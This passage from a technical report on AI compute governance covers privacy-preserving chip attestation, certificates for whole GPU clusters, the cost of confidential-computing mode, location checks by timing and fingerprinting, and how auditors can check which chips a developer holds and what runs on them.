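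The evidence itself can also identify a chip. If only one chip in the country runs a particular combination of driver and settings, the inspector can recognise it under any pseudonym. A regulator could accept proof that the firmware is on the approved list without asking for the exact version. Such zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Ounsworth and colleagues recommend them for highly sensitive facts, but warn that they add complexity and may be slow.

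### Simpler measures

Most inspections could avoid the worst leaks without new cryptography. The verifier should check the evidence locally, so that the manufacturer doesn't receive it. It should also download the full list of revoked certificates at regular intervals instead of asking about one chip at a time. The manufacturer then learns that someone fetched the list but not which chips they were checking. Intel's tools for local SGX verification already work this way. The drawback is that the verifier doesn't learn of new revocations until its next download.

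If the verifier has to be online, the developer can at least find out what will happen to its data. Birkholz and colleagues suggest in the IETF's main architecture document that a device may require the verifier's own attestation before sending it any evidence. This would show which software would process the evidence. The verifier's operator could still keep records if that software allowed it, so the developer would have to examine the code.

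Giving each relying party a separate certificate can stop them from matching their records, but only if each certificate covers a different key. Two certificates for the same key contain the same public key, which identifies the chip as well as a serial number would. The second certificates that Caliptra chips can hold have this weakness when several issuers certify the same local identity key.

The verifier can solve the problem more easily by issuing its own pseudonyms. It could hash each chip's identifier together with the relying party's name and a secret that only the verifier holds. A regulator and a customer would then receive different pseudonyms for the same GPU, but each could still detect duplicates. Without the secret, anyone with a list of chip identifiers could compute the pseudonyms.

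Many relying parties need only a total. After checking every chip, the verifier could sign a statement such as "1,000 different genuine H100s, all running approved firmware". If the exact number is too revealing, the verifier could certify that the developer has more than 500 chips. The developer could also give the inspector a hash of the full list of chips, mixed with a random number so that nobody can guess the contents. In a later dispute, the developer would have to produce a list that matched the hash, so it could not invent a new one.

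| Measure | What it hides | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Local checking | Evidence, from the manufacturer | Revocation queries, and all the evidence to whoever runs the verifier |
| Downloaded revocation list | Which chips someone is checking | The time of each download |
| Pseudonyms from the verifier | Links between relying parties' records | Every chip's identity, to the verifier |
| Totals instead of lists | Individual chips, from the relying party | The full list, to the verifier |
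| DAA | Individual chips, from the verifier as well | The number of chips, and any unusual settings |

For a domestic inspection, a regulator could run the verifier and pass on only totals. This would probably protect developers well enough and cost far less than DAA. The regulator would still hold the list, so the law should specify who may see it and when the regulator must delete it. DAA is more useful when the two sides cannot agree on anyone to hold the list, as in a check between rival governments.

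### Monitoring AI use without reading the data

A developer's users also have privacy to protect. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that preventing misuse doesn't require people to give up private AI services. TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the protected areas that confidential computing creates. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but gives the author's own views.

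The proposal would let an auditor check how software handles data without seeing the data. A company would run its AI model inside a protected environment, with software that puts every request through safety filters and access controls and keeps a tamper-evident log. The hardware would attest that exactly this software was running. The auditor would review the code and check the attestations but never read a user's conversation. The same method could show whether a government was using AI for surveillance.

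Gloria Z argues that companies already have a commercial reason to build most of this technology. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs in which the user's device checks a server's attestation before sending it data, and an auditor could use a similar process. This commercial interest is a good reason to expect the technology to improve, but a weaker reason to expect it to withstand attacks by a government, because, as Gloria Z acknowledges, a company gains little by protecting its service against such powerful adversaries.

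The proposal's largest gap is undeclared computing power. An attestation covers one protected environment, and the same machine can run a second one without the filters. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. An operator who hid 1% of this capacity could use it to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days.

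Closing the gap would require more measurement, which can leak private information. An auditor might use the chips' performance counters to compare declared work with actual use, but researchers have shown that these counters can reveal secrets from inside a protected environment. The timing and volume of network traffic can also help identify individual users. Requiring every chip in the building to attest would give the auditor the developer's full inventory. Pseudonyms or totals could limit this disclosure, so the auditor would still need the techniques for hiding chips' identities even if the monitoring software kept users' data perfectly private.

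The biggest unanswered question in Gloria Z's post is whether anyone should trust the manufacturer's root keys. Gloria Z suggests spreading this trust over several parties and moving towards open hardware designs, and is optimistic that the other security problems can be fixed. Cankaya is less optimistic in a working paper from the same institute, but the two proposals address different needs. Private monitoring suits a company that wants to reassure its users and a regulator at once, whereas Cankaya assumes that the inspected state may attack its own hardware.

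## How to certify a whole cluster

Suppose a developer shows an inspector valid attestations from 1,000 different GPUs. The inspector then knows that 1,000 genuine chips responded, but not whether they work together. They could be in ten buildings with slow connections between them, which would make it hard to train one large model on them. A developer that wanted to look smaller could present one cluster of 1,000 GPUs as ten unrelated clusters of 100. It could also leave chips out, because the attestations don't show whether it has more.

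Besides GPUs, a cluster contains processors that send them work, switches that determine which GPUs can exchange data, and network cards that connect the servers. A cluster certificate is a signed statement that a named set of devices forms one cluster in a stated configuration. It would cover all of these components along with the GPUs.

### Building the certificate

An issuer could build such a certificate in six steps.

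1. The operator declares every GPU, processor, switch and network card, and lists which port each cable connects to which.
2. The issuer sends each device a nonce and checks its evidence. For an NVIDIA GPU, this includes the chain of five certificates that Gu and colleagues describe.
3. Neighbouring devices authenticate each other. The devices at the two ends of a link exchange nonces over that link, and each signs the other's nonce together with its own identifier and port number. They also agree on a key to encrypt the link, so that a device inserted later cannot read the traffic.
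4. Each device adds its neighbours to its signed evidence. The issuer checks that every link appears twice, once from each end, and that every neighbour is on the operator's list.
5. The issuer signs the full list of devices and links, with their firmware versions, the location and the date.
6. The issuer sets an expiry date.

Step 4 can expose a GPU that the operator left out, because a switch connected to it would report an undeclared neighbour. This check would not detect a second cluster with no cable to the first.

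The devices have to identify their neighbours themselves, because the operator controls the host computer and could make it report any layout. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the same requirement in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, though their purpose is to protect AI models from theft by the most capable states. They call for accelerators to authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host. They warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that AI companies must approach chip makers while a design can still change.

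Signatures cannot show how long a cable is, so an operator could join two sites with optical fibre and the devices at each end would still authenticate each other. Timing would help, because light in fibre travels about 200 metres per microsecond, and ten kilometres of fibre would therefore add about 100 microseconds to a round trip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a median of 14.5 microseconds for a small encrypted write between two GPUs in one server. A GPU that timed replies from a connected GPU could therefore rule out ten kilometres of fibre between them, but probably not 50 metres, which would add only half a microsecond. The manufacturer would have to include those timings in the signed evidence.

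### Who should sign it

The operator knows the cabling and replaces faulty parts, so it can keep the list more accurate than anyone else. But its signature on a cluster certificate, like one on a device certificate, doesn't help an inspector who is checking the operator.

A vendor can recognise its own devices, and in its latest racks NVIDIA makes the GPUs, processors, switches and network cards. But a vendor cannot directly see how a customer has cabled the building, so it would have to rely on the devices' reports or the customer's description. It would also learn the layout of every customer's cluster. If a cluster contained another company's accelerators, the vendor could only repeat that company's verdict on them.

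An independent authority can send its own nonces, visit the site and compare the list with the racks. But it would struggle to keep the list current, because it is not there when a technician swaps a part. The best arrangement is probably for the operator to draft and update the list, for the devices to confirm it with signed evidence, and for the authority to sign only if the evidence matches the list. Vendors would still certify the individual devices. Until devices can sign a list of their neighbours, the authority would have to trace a sample of the cables by hand.

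### Attesting a processor and its GPUs together

Intel's combined check of a processor and NVIDIA GPUs can now cover up to eight GPUs in one request, so a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would need 2,048 requests. The result does not describe the links between the GPUs. It also does not prove that the processor and the GPUs share a machine, because the GPUs may be in a different server from the software that requests the check.

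Joint checks were harder to obtain a year earlier. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes tests on early-access Google Cloud machines. Compatibility problems kept Intel's combined check from working, so the researchers linked the two checks by hand.

1. The client sent a nonce to a server program inside the confidential virtual machine.
2. The program generated a key pair and a certificate for its network connection. It put the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the processor's signed evidence.
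3. The client checked that evidence and opened an encrypted connection that used the same certificate.
4. Over this connection, the program attested the GPU and returned NVIDIA's signed result, which the client then checked.

The shared certificate shows the client that the GPU result came from the virtual machine it just checked, but the program itself chose the GPU's nonce. This is acceptable if the client has examined and approved the program, but an inspector should supply the GPU's nonce directly.

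The study also notes that the GPU's evidence covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the processor and the GPU, and only a check on the processor's side would detect it.

Even after a successful check, CENSUS had to trust code it could not examine. The researchers rebuilt the Intel program that signs the processor's evidence and got a matching hash. They could not do the same for the Intel module that isolates virtual machines, because Intel had published no way to rebuild it. Google let them verify the virtual machine's start-up firmware but did not publish its source code. They also found an apparently accidental bug in Intel's attestation service and concluded that users should compare the service's result with the original evidence. These findings come from one pre-release configuration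 at one cloud company, so they don't show how often such problems occur.

### Switches and whole racks

NVIDIA's switch trays carry attestation keys that NVIDIA certifies, so an inspector can check that a switch is genuine. Its routing settings are harder to check. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a server with eight B300 GPUs connected by two NVSwitches, NVIDIA's switches for traffic between GPUs. Host software called Fabric Manager divides the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight, and each tenant gets one group. When the researchers ran two tenants at once, each with two GPUs, each tenant saw only its own pair.

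A tenant on this server could attest the processor and GPUs and see a map of the connections. It could not verify the Fabric Manager program, its settings or the switches' routing tables, so it had to trust the host for all three. An operator can also activate or remove a group in 10 to 20 seconds, and a certificate that listed the old grouping would then be wrong. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that can attest and having it sign the routing state.

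NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that NVIDIA says is in full production. It encrypts traffic between CPUs, between GPUs and to other devices. According to NVIDIA, customers can verify that the rack's CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload match reference values that NVIDIA supplies. These checks would cover most of a cluster certificate's contents for one rack, though the list omits switches. It is also unclear how NVIDIA could supply reference values for a training program that a customer wrote.

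In the abstract of a conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) call it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and NVSwitches as one trusted system. One open problem they list is how to bind the components together so that nobody can substitute a part or relay its responses from elsewhere. That binding distinguishes a cluster certificate from a long list of device certificates. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would fill 228 of these racks, and the issuer would also have to certify the network between them.

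### What confidential mode costs

An issuer that relied on NVIDIA's confidential mode would be asking the developer to accept slower computers. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on one server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs by running the same work with the protections on and off.

| Work | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Running an 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 1 | 34–39% lower output |
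| Running a 72-billion-parameter model, modified software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned | 8 | About 3% lower output |
| The same model, tuned | 4 | About 1.5% lower output |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time per step |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time per step |
| Training a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only some of them at a time | 8 | 11% more time per step |

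The GPUs calculate almost as fast as before, but sending them commands and data takes longer. Each command from the processor takes about 12 microseconds more, and one common program for running models issues about 185 commands for every step of output, which adds roughly 2.3 milliseconds per step. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. Training requires GPUs to exchange data constantly, and encryption slowed the links between them by 10–18%, a loss that software cannot recover.

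Yin and Wang, of the company Phala, found larger losses on a B300, where output fell 13–27% when running several models. They too found that calculation was almost unaffected. In one test, changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss. Most of their figures come from single runs, so the large effects are more reliable than the exact percentages. Both studies suggest that much of the slowdown in running models comes from software written for unprotected GPUs.

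Neither study measured a cluster of many servers, where confidential mode may slow training much more. GPUs in large clusters normally send data straight to the network card (GPUDirect RDMA). According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode blocks this on the system they tested, so data for another server has to pass through the processors at both ends. Even if training still took only 10–13% longer, a developer with 16,384 GPUs would need about 1,640 to 2,130 more to finish on the same date. The developer might prefer to turn on confidential mode only for inspections. The inspector could still count the chips, but the certificate would describe settings that the cluster did not use for its work. TDISP, a new standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines, may let GPUs send data straight to the network card in confidential mode, and NVIDIA includes it in the Vera Rubin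 rack.

### Certificates based on timing instead of keys

Many rented GPUs cannot perform attestation, or their operators do not offer it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, propose identifying such a GPU by its physical timing. A GPU contains many small processing units, and each takes a slightly different time to read from a given part of memory. A customer runs a program that measures and maps these delays. The program then produces a certificate from a summary of the map, hashes of the code and settings, and measurements of the network. Anyone can check the certificate without a GPU or a vendor's key.

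The researchers rented five GPUs: a V100, an H200, an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a B200. They kept the RTX 5090 under full load for six hours and mapped it 358 times. The typical delay varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average, so the map is stable enough to serve as a fingerprint.

To test whether fingerprints differ, the study compared the RTX 5090 with the RTX PRO 6000. A program had to match each of the 358 processing units across the two chips to the right chip using only the pattern of its delays, and it made no mistakes. This result is weaker than it sounds because the two chips are different products. An inspector would usually need to tell apart two GPUs of the same model, which the study did not test. It cites earlier work that did, but gives no error rate of its own for that task.

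The method distinguished GPU designs more convincingly. The V100's memory behaved as a single block. The H200's processing units divided into two groups of 66, and the B200's into two groups of 74, with delays about 30 cycles longer between groups. A provider that billed for a B200 but supplied a V100 would therefore have trouble hiding the substitution.

The certificate also gives a rough location. A quick exchange between the GPU and a computer at a known place limits how far away the GPU can be. The researchers used 169 measuring points, discarding one as faulty. They placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed site and rejected all 11 false sites. A test with fewer points accepted Reykjavik as well as the true site, Sofia. An operator can delay a GPU's replies to make it seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

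Despite the word "topology" in its name, this certificate describes the inside of one GPU, not the links between GPUs. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that it cannot show which firmware is running or stop an operator from refusing the test. It also uses no secret key, so a developer that had recorded a GPU's map could try to feed the same timings to an inspector later. The study did not test this kind of forgery. The method would be most useful as a cheap second check on older chips, with the inspector's own staff running the program.

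### Keeping the certificate current

Suppose a cluster has 16,384 GPUs and the operator replaces 5% of them each year (an assumed rate, not a measured one). That is about 819 replacements a year, or 2.2 a day. A certificate listing every GPU would become inaccurate after 11 hours on average, and after 30 days it would list about 67 GPUs that were no longer there. These figures leave out processors, switches, cables and firmware updates.

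The real number of changes could be higher. In the Vera Rubin rack, GPUs sit in trays of four. If an operator replaced the whole tray whenever one GPU failed, up to 3,276 entries would change each year, or about nine a day. NVIDIA says technicians can swap trays without interrupting work on the rack. The cluster at the end of a training run may therefore differ from the one the issuer certified at the start.

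The issuer could deal with this by signing a new certificate every day. The cryptography would take little computation. If the issuer hashed the entries in pairs, as a transparency log does, replacing one GPU would change only the 14 hashes above its entry, because 16,384 is 2^14. The issuer would then sign the new top hash.

Replacement GPUs would take more effort to enrol, because an authority that connected its own equipment to each one would have to visit twice a day. It could instead enrol and seal 100 spares in one visit, enough for about 45 days. The operator would install them as needed, and the next day's attestations would show which ones were in use.

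Some inspections don't need an exact list of GPUs. A certificate could state that at least 16,300 of the named GPUs were present, and at this rate of replacement it would stay true for about 37 days. This would show that a developer had a cluster of at least that size, but not that the developer had added no other GPUs.

The developer could repair removed GPUs in which only some parts had failed and use them elsewhere. If the 819 GPUs removed in a year were at least as powerful as H100s, they would exceed the threshold of about 750 H100s at which the US rule on remote access begins to apply. Before removing a GPU's entry, an issuer should therefore ask for proof that the GPU was destroyed, returned or sold.

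### Mixed and disaggregated machines

Certifying a cluster is harder when its parts come from several companies, or when an operator combines processors, accelerators and memory from separate boxes for each job. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed the attestation of such machines as an open problem in 2024.

Attestation within a single server has clearly progressed since then. Intel's service covers Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs, and *EnclaveX* (2026) extends this to AMD processors. In its design, software inside the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and checks the reply, while an outside party checks the processor's report on that virtual machine. The outside party can accept either brand of processor, but it needs each manufacturer's root keys and reference values.

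Another approach is to make the accelerator less dependent on the processor. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the processor's protections. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and checks its own sequence of tasks. An issuer certifying a mixed cluster of such accelerators would not have to trust every brand of processor in it. But chips already in data centres do not have this design.

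Certifying a cluster across servers remains a largely open problem. Nertney and Gilson report that manufacturers implement attestation inconsistently and that standards for attestation policies have gaps. Each inconsistency or gap would force the issuer of a mixed cluster's certificate to write special rules for one brand. Even a single AI service may now use different kinds of accelerator, since NVIDIA offers its Vera Rubin racks for use alongside racks of Groq 3 LPX chips.

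Operators also increasingly split a model's work between two groups of GPUs, one that processes the user's request and one that generates the reply. The GPUs that work together can then change with demand. For such a system, an issuer would do better to certify a pool of devices and the rules for combining them than to certify any one arrangement. The software that combines the devices would then also have to attest, and keep a signed record of each arrangement.

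## How to check which accelerators and clusters a developer uses

An auditor who wants to know which chips a developer uses has to check four separate claims:

- This chip is genuine.
- It is at the declared site.
- It took part in a particular training run.
- The developer uses no others.

A device identity certificate supports the claim that a chip is genuine. It also helps auditors check claims about location and training runs, because a timing measurement or an activity log is of little use until they know which chip produced it. It cannot show that the developer has no other chips, because auditors challenge only the chips the developer declares.

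Suppose a developer declares 10,000 GPUs at a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. An audit would take seven steps.

| Step | Certificate the auditor needs | Whose signature the auditor relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the declared inventory | One for the developer's own signing key | The developer's |
| 2. Match it with production and sales records | One for the record-keeper's key | The manufacturer's or a registry's |
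| 3. Challenge the chips | A device identity certificate for each chip | The issuer's, then each chip's |
| 4. Test location | The same, and one for each timing server | Each chip's and the server operator's |
| 5. Inspect a sample on site | The device identity certificates again | The inspectors', on their report |
| 6. Tie chips to a training run | Device identity certificates | Each chip's, on its activity log, and the firmware signer's |
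| 7. Repeat | A dated cluster certificate | The cluster certificate's issuer |

### The inventory and the paper trail

The developer lists each GPU's identifier, model, site and rack, notes whether it owns or rents the chip, and signs the list. The signature stops the developer from substituting another list after the auditor announces which racks to open, but it doesn't guarantee that the list is accurate. The choice of certificate issuer makes no difference at this stage because no chip has signed anything yet.

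The auditor then compares the list with production and sales records. For US exports, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes which papers to follow for a random sample of chips: the export licence, the invoice, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving report. It rates this check's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. The trail can also be long, because some customers buy from server makers or from small resellers supplied by a distributor, rather than directly from NVIDIA. The US government's export records add up shipments over time and do not show what a site holds now.

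If the manufacturer's list of chips is the only one, an auditor cannot tell whether a chip is missing from it. An independent issuer that enrolled chips at the factory would have a second list to compare it with, as would any other issuer that observed production itself.

### Challenging the chips

The auditor now sends every GPU a nonce, checks the signed evidence it returns and counts the distinct identifiers. This takes little effort per chip, so the auditor doesn't need to sample.

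Requiring a second issuer's certificate, or signatures from three of five issuers, would make it harder for someone with a stolen signing key to pass off fake GPUs as real. It would not protect against manufacturer firmware that falsifies attestation reports.

### What a 10-millisecond reply shows

To test location, the auditor uses a landmark server, a computer at a known address that sends the GPU a nonce and times the signed reply. Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signals had to travel both ways, so the average one-way trip took at most 5 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the GPU is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres from the server. For a round trip of *t* milliseconds,

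distance ≤ ½ × *t* × 200 km.

This is an upper bound because the 10 milliseconds also include every other cause of delay, such as network switches, detours in the cable and the time the GPU takes to sign. If these took 6 milliseconds, only 4 were left for travel, and the GPU is within 400 kilometres. The auditor doesn't know how long these delays took, so it is safest to subtract nothing.

A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres around a server in Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur but falls well short of mainland China. If the operator adds 20 milliseconds of delay, the reading rises to 30 milliseconds and the radius to 3,000 kilometres. The circle then includes much of southern China, so the auditor can no longer rule China out. Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time one-sided evidence because a fast reply shows that the GPU is near, but a slow one does not show that it is far away.

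O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a GPU is in a restricted location when its reply is too slow to rule that out. This would penalize sites with congested connections, so the auditor should time each GPU repeatedly and keep the fastest reply. Each reply time gives an upper bound on the GPU's distance, and the fastest gives the tightest bound.

Making a chip seem closer is much harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and fast links can shorten delays enough to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This can fool an auditor who estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not one who uses the physical limit on signal speed in fibre. Radio links and lasers in space are a partial exception, since their signals travel faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. An auditor who suspected such a link should allow 1,500 kilometres for a 10-millisecond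 reply, which in this example still excludes mainland China.

The precision of the location estimate depends on how close the nearest honest server is. In Alpay and Alpay's tests, a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds between the B200 and the nearest measuring point put the GPU within 79 kilometres of that point. For the V100, the tightest limit was 298 kilometres. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus up to $1 million for firmware, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives less than $1 million over several years. Both cite the same 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, so a government should check that report before setting a budget.

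The identity certificate matters here because an operator might leave a decoy in Malaysia and ship the real GPU elsewhere. The decoy cannot sign without the GPU's private key, but if someone has extracted that key, the decoy passes no matter how many issuers certified the key. Independent servers would therefore improve this test more than an independent issuer would. Avellar and Grunewald assign the server network to chip manufacturers, but an auditor who doubts the manufacturer should run their own servers or combine readings from several server operators. O'Gara and colleagues describe a method that still works when an attacker controls some of the servers.

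A developer that doesn't want to reveal its sites could let the hardware measure its distance from the servers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG device, whose guarantee processor sits in a tamper-proof enclosure, could then sign only the claim that it is in an allowed area. The auditor would have to trust the firmware that checked this.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying GPUs by small manufacturing differences instead of by a key stored on the chip, which an attacker might extract with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams. They note that NVIDIA did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access.

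One fingerprinting program makes a GPU's processing units race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs between GPUs and serves as a fingerprint. The program also takes a seed, a number that changes which threads race and how long each waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a GPU is sold, someone runs the program with many secret seeds and stores the results. The auditor later sends an unused seed from that set, so the operator cannot answer with an old recording, as it could with Alpay and Alpay's timing map.

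Tee and Happel tested fingerprinting on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs of each. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs was right every time. They have not shown that fingerprints are stable over years, across temperatures or after transport, or distinct among thousands of GPUs.

Timing is a bigger problem for this use. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who made the program 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the GPU, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide another 2,900 kilometres of distance. The fingerprint is therefore a more promising test of identity than of location. Whoever records the fingerprints before sale must still be trusted as a certificate issuer would be, because a false entry in the database would do the same damage as a false certificate.

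### Choosing 299 chips to visit

An auditor can visit the building to confirm that the chips that responded are there. Checking all 10,000 would take too long, so the auditor picks some at random from the signed inventory.

Suppose 1% of the entries are false, meaning that the listed GPU is absent, fake or somewhere else. As with the chips that a laboratory opens, the chance that *n* random entries include no false one is about 0.99^*n*. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the auditor needs this to be no more than 0.05:

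*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07.

The auditor must therefore visit 299 chips. For a large inventory, this number hardly depends on the inventory's size, so 299 would also be enough for 100,000 GPUs. For an inventory of 1,000 with ten false entries, 258 would be enough. The number of visits depends heavily on the share of false entries. If only 0.1% were false, the auditor would need to visit 2,995 chips.

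Even a clean sample cannot reveal GPUs missing from the inventory, because the auditor drew it from that same list.

Inspectors have to watch for staged evidence. Avellar and Grunewald report that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the smugglers put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on the dummy servers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They advise inspectors to get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, examine labels for tampering and check that the equipment works. Inspectors can use serial numbers as a quick screen and a signed reply from the running chip as confirmation.

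The inspector should also make sure that the reply comes from the server in front of them. They can disconnect the server from the network and attach their own equipment, or switch it off and see whether replies with its GPUs' identifiers stop.

Auditors can inspect less suspicious sites more cheaply by video. Staff can carry a camera through the building while the auditor tells them which rack to open and gives them a code to hold up. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as moderately effective, because AI-generated video could replace the real footage. Fixed cameras can have their own identity certificates, but the auditor then also relies on whoever certified the camera.

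An auditor could instead demand that the developer send specific chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it for export controls. The embassy would need to power up each chip and challenge it, because a replica can carry the right serial number.

The pending Chip Security Act would accept site inspections, signals from chips or sworn statements by companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A sworn statement would give the auditor little more than the signed inventory already did.

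At this step, who employs the inspectors matters more than who issues the certificates. NVIDIA inspects some customers' sites itself, but it may lose a sale if it reports a problem. An independent issuer could enrol GPUs and check its seals during the same inspection visit. If several issuers shared the certification, they could send a joint team, so that one corrupt inspector couldn't approve an empty rack.

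### Shavit's signed training records

NVIDIA's attestation reports don't cover the training program, so they don't show what a genuine GPU at the right address was running. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) contains the best-known proposal for linking chips to training runs. The proposal uses the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

1. At random moments, firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights then in its memory.
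2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy. It either stores the hash where only firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings and regular copies of the full set of weights.
4. The inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the stored hashes.
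5. For each hash, the developer must produce a matching transcript. The inspector reruns short stretches of the training and checks that the results come close to the saved weights.

The copying has to happen at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy. The rerun happens on computers that both sides trust, so the inspector never takes away the data or the model.

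Shavit also calculated how many chips to inspect. On his assumptions, a run of about 10²⁵ operations would occupy 314 H100s for a year, or 0.314% of a developer's 100,000 chips. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run hold at least one from the past 30 days. Inspecting a random chip then has a 0.298% chance of finding evidence. The formula that gave 299 chips now gives 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching the run. The same chance of catching a run about 13 times as large would take only 60 inspections, because the run would occupy more of the chips.

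The weak point is the transcript, which a developer might fake. For example, the developer could claim that the saved weights were only the random starting point and that no training had happened yet. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a known formula generates from a short seed. He left a provably secure method to later research. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) developed checks against all the attacks published by then but did not prove that they would withstand new ones. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed such methods among those that need research and lack working prototypes.

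An independent issuer would help only a little with these records. Its certificate would show which chip signed a hash, but the manufacturer's firmware would determine what is saved, and Shavit acknowledges that a manufacturer could collude with a developer to disable the logging. The auditor would need an outside review of that firmware. If several issuers shared the work, they should all have to approve the firmware as well as the keys.

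### Signed totals and outside sensors

O'Gara and colleagues describe a simpler record, in which each chip signs a measure of how much computing it has done. Suppose a developer says a run of 10²⁵ operations used all 10,000 GPUs, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That run should have taken about 29 days. If the signed totals show 60 days of work at that rate, the developer has to explain the other 31 days. The H100 already has counters for such quantities, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they exist for debugging and firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against a dishonest operator.

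A total also doesn't show which run the work belonged to. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer could split one run between two supposedly separate clusters that occasionally exchange averaged updates to the model. Each cluster's records could then look like those of a smaller run. The auditor would have to compare the weights at both sites to see that they belonged to one model.

Researchers have made more progress with measurements from outside the chip. Earlier classifiers could recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only when operators cooperated, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no systematic tests against deliberate disguise. Kimpson (2026) has since run one in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that measures the current in a cable without cutting into it, on a GPU's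 power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and answering queries. He then tried five ways of disguising forbidden training.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, disguised or not. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A single alarm is a poor basis for a rate, but if that rate held, 1,000 separately monitored GPUs would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. The monitor also has to learn from a recording of permitted work. If the developer secretly trains during that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a problem.

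Kimpson's method can show that a GPU was not training when it was not supposed to be, but it can't identify which model a GPU trained. The auditor needs no certificate from the chip, but relies on the sensor and on a physical check that the sensor's cable leads to the right GPU. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also proposes a classifier for hidden training. If the classifier's telemetry passes through the developer's machines, the auditor would want the chip to sign it.

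Network traffic can provide more information about the work itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that taps a cluster's traffic and records it for later checks against the declared work. The proposal does not cover undeclared computers.

### Repeating the audit

An audit goes out of date as developers move, sell and replace chips, so the auditor has to come back, preferably on unpredictable dates. Repeat visits also make up for small samples. If 0.1% of the entries are false, one visit that checks 299 chips has a 26% chance of finding one, but four visits in a year, each with a fresh sample of that size, have a 70% chance.

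Ordinary repairs may be less of an obstacle than they seem. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have about 74 replacements a year, and an exact cluster certificate would need updating every five days on average. A frontier developer's replacement rate could be quite different.

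A manufacturer that already runs an online service can repeat the remote checks daily at little cost. An independent authority could do the same using the device certificates it had issued, but it would need staff to enrol replacement chips. If several issuers had to sign every new cluster certificate, one slow issuer might leave the certificate out of date. It would make more sense for them to share chip enrolment and let one body issue the routine updates.

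### Rented capacity

A developer that rents GPUs may not know their identifiers or have any sales records, so the auditor needs a signed record from the cloud company showing which GPUs served which customer and when. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and hardware types for billing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but each sees only its own customers. Avellar and Grunewald list audits of the capacity cloud companies supply as a new method with medium effectiveness.

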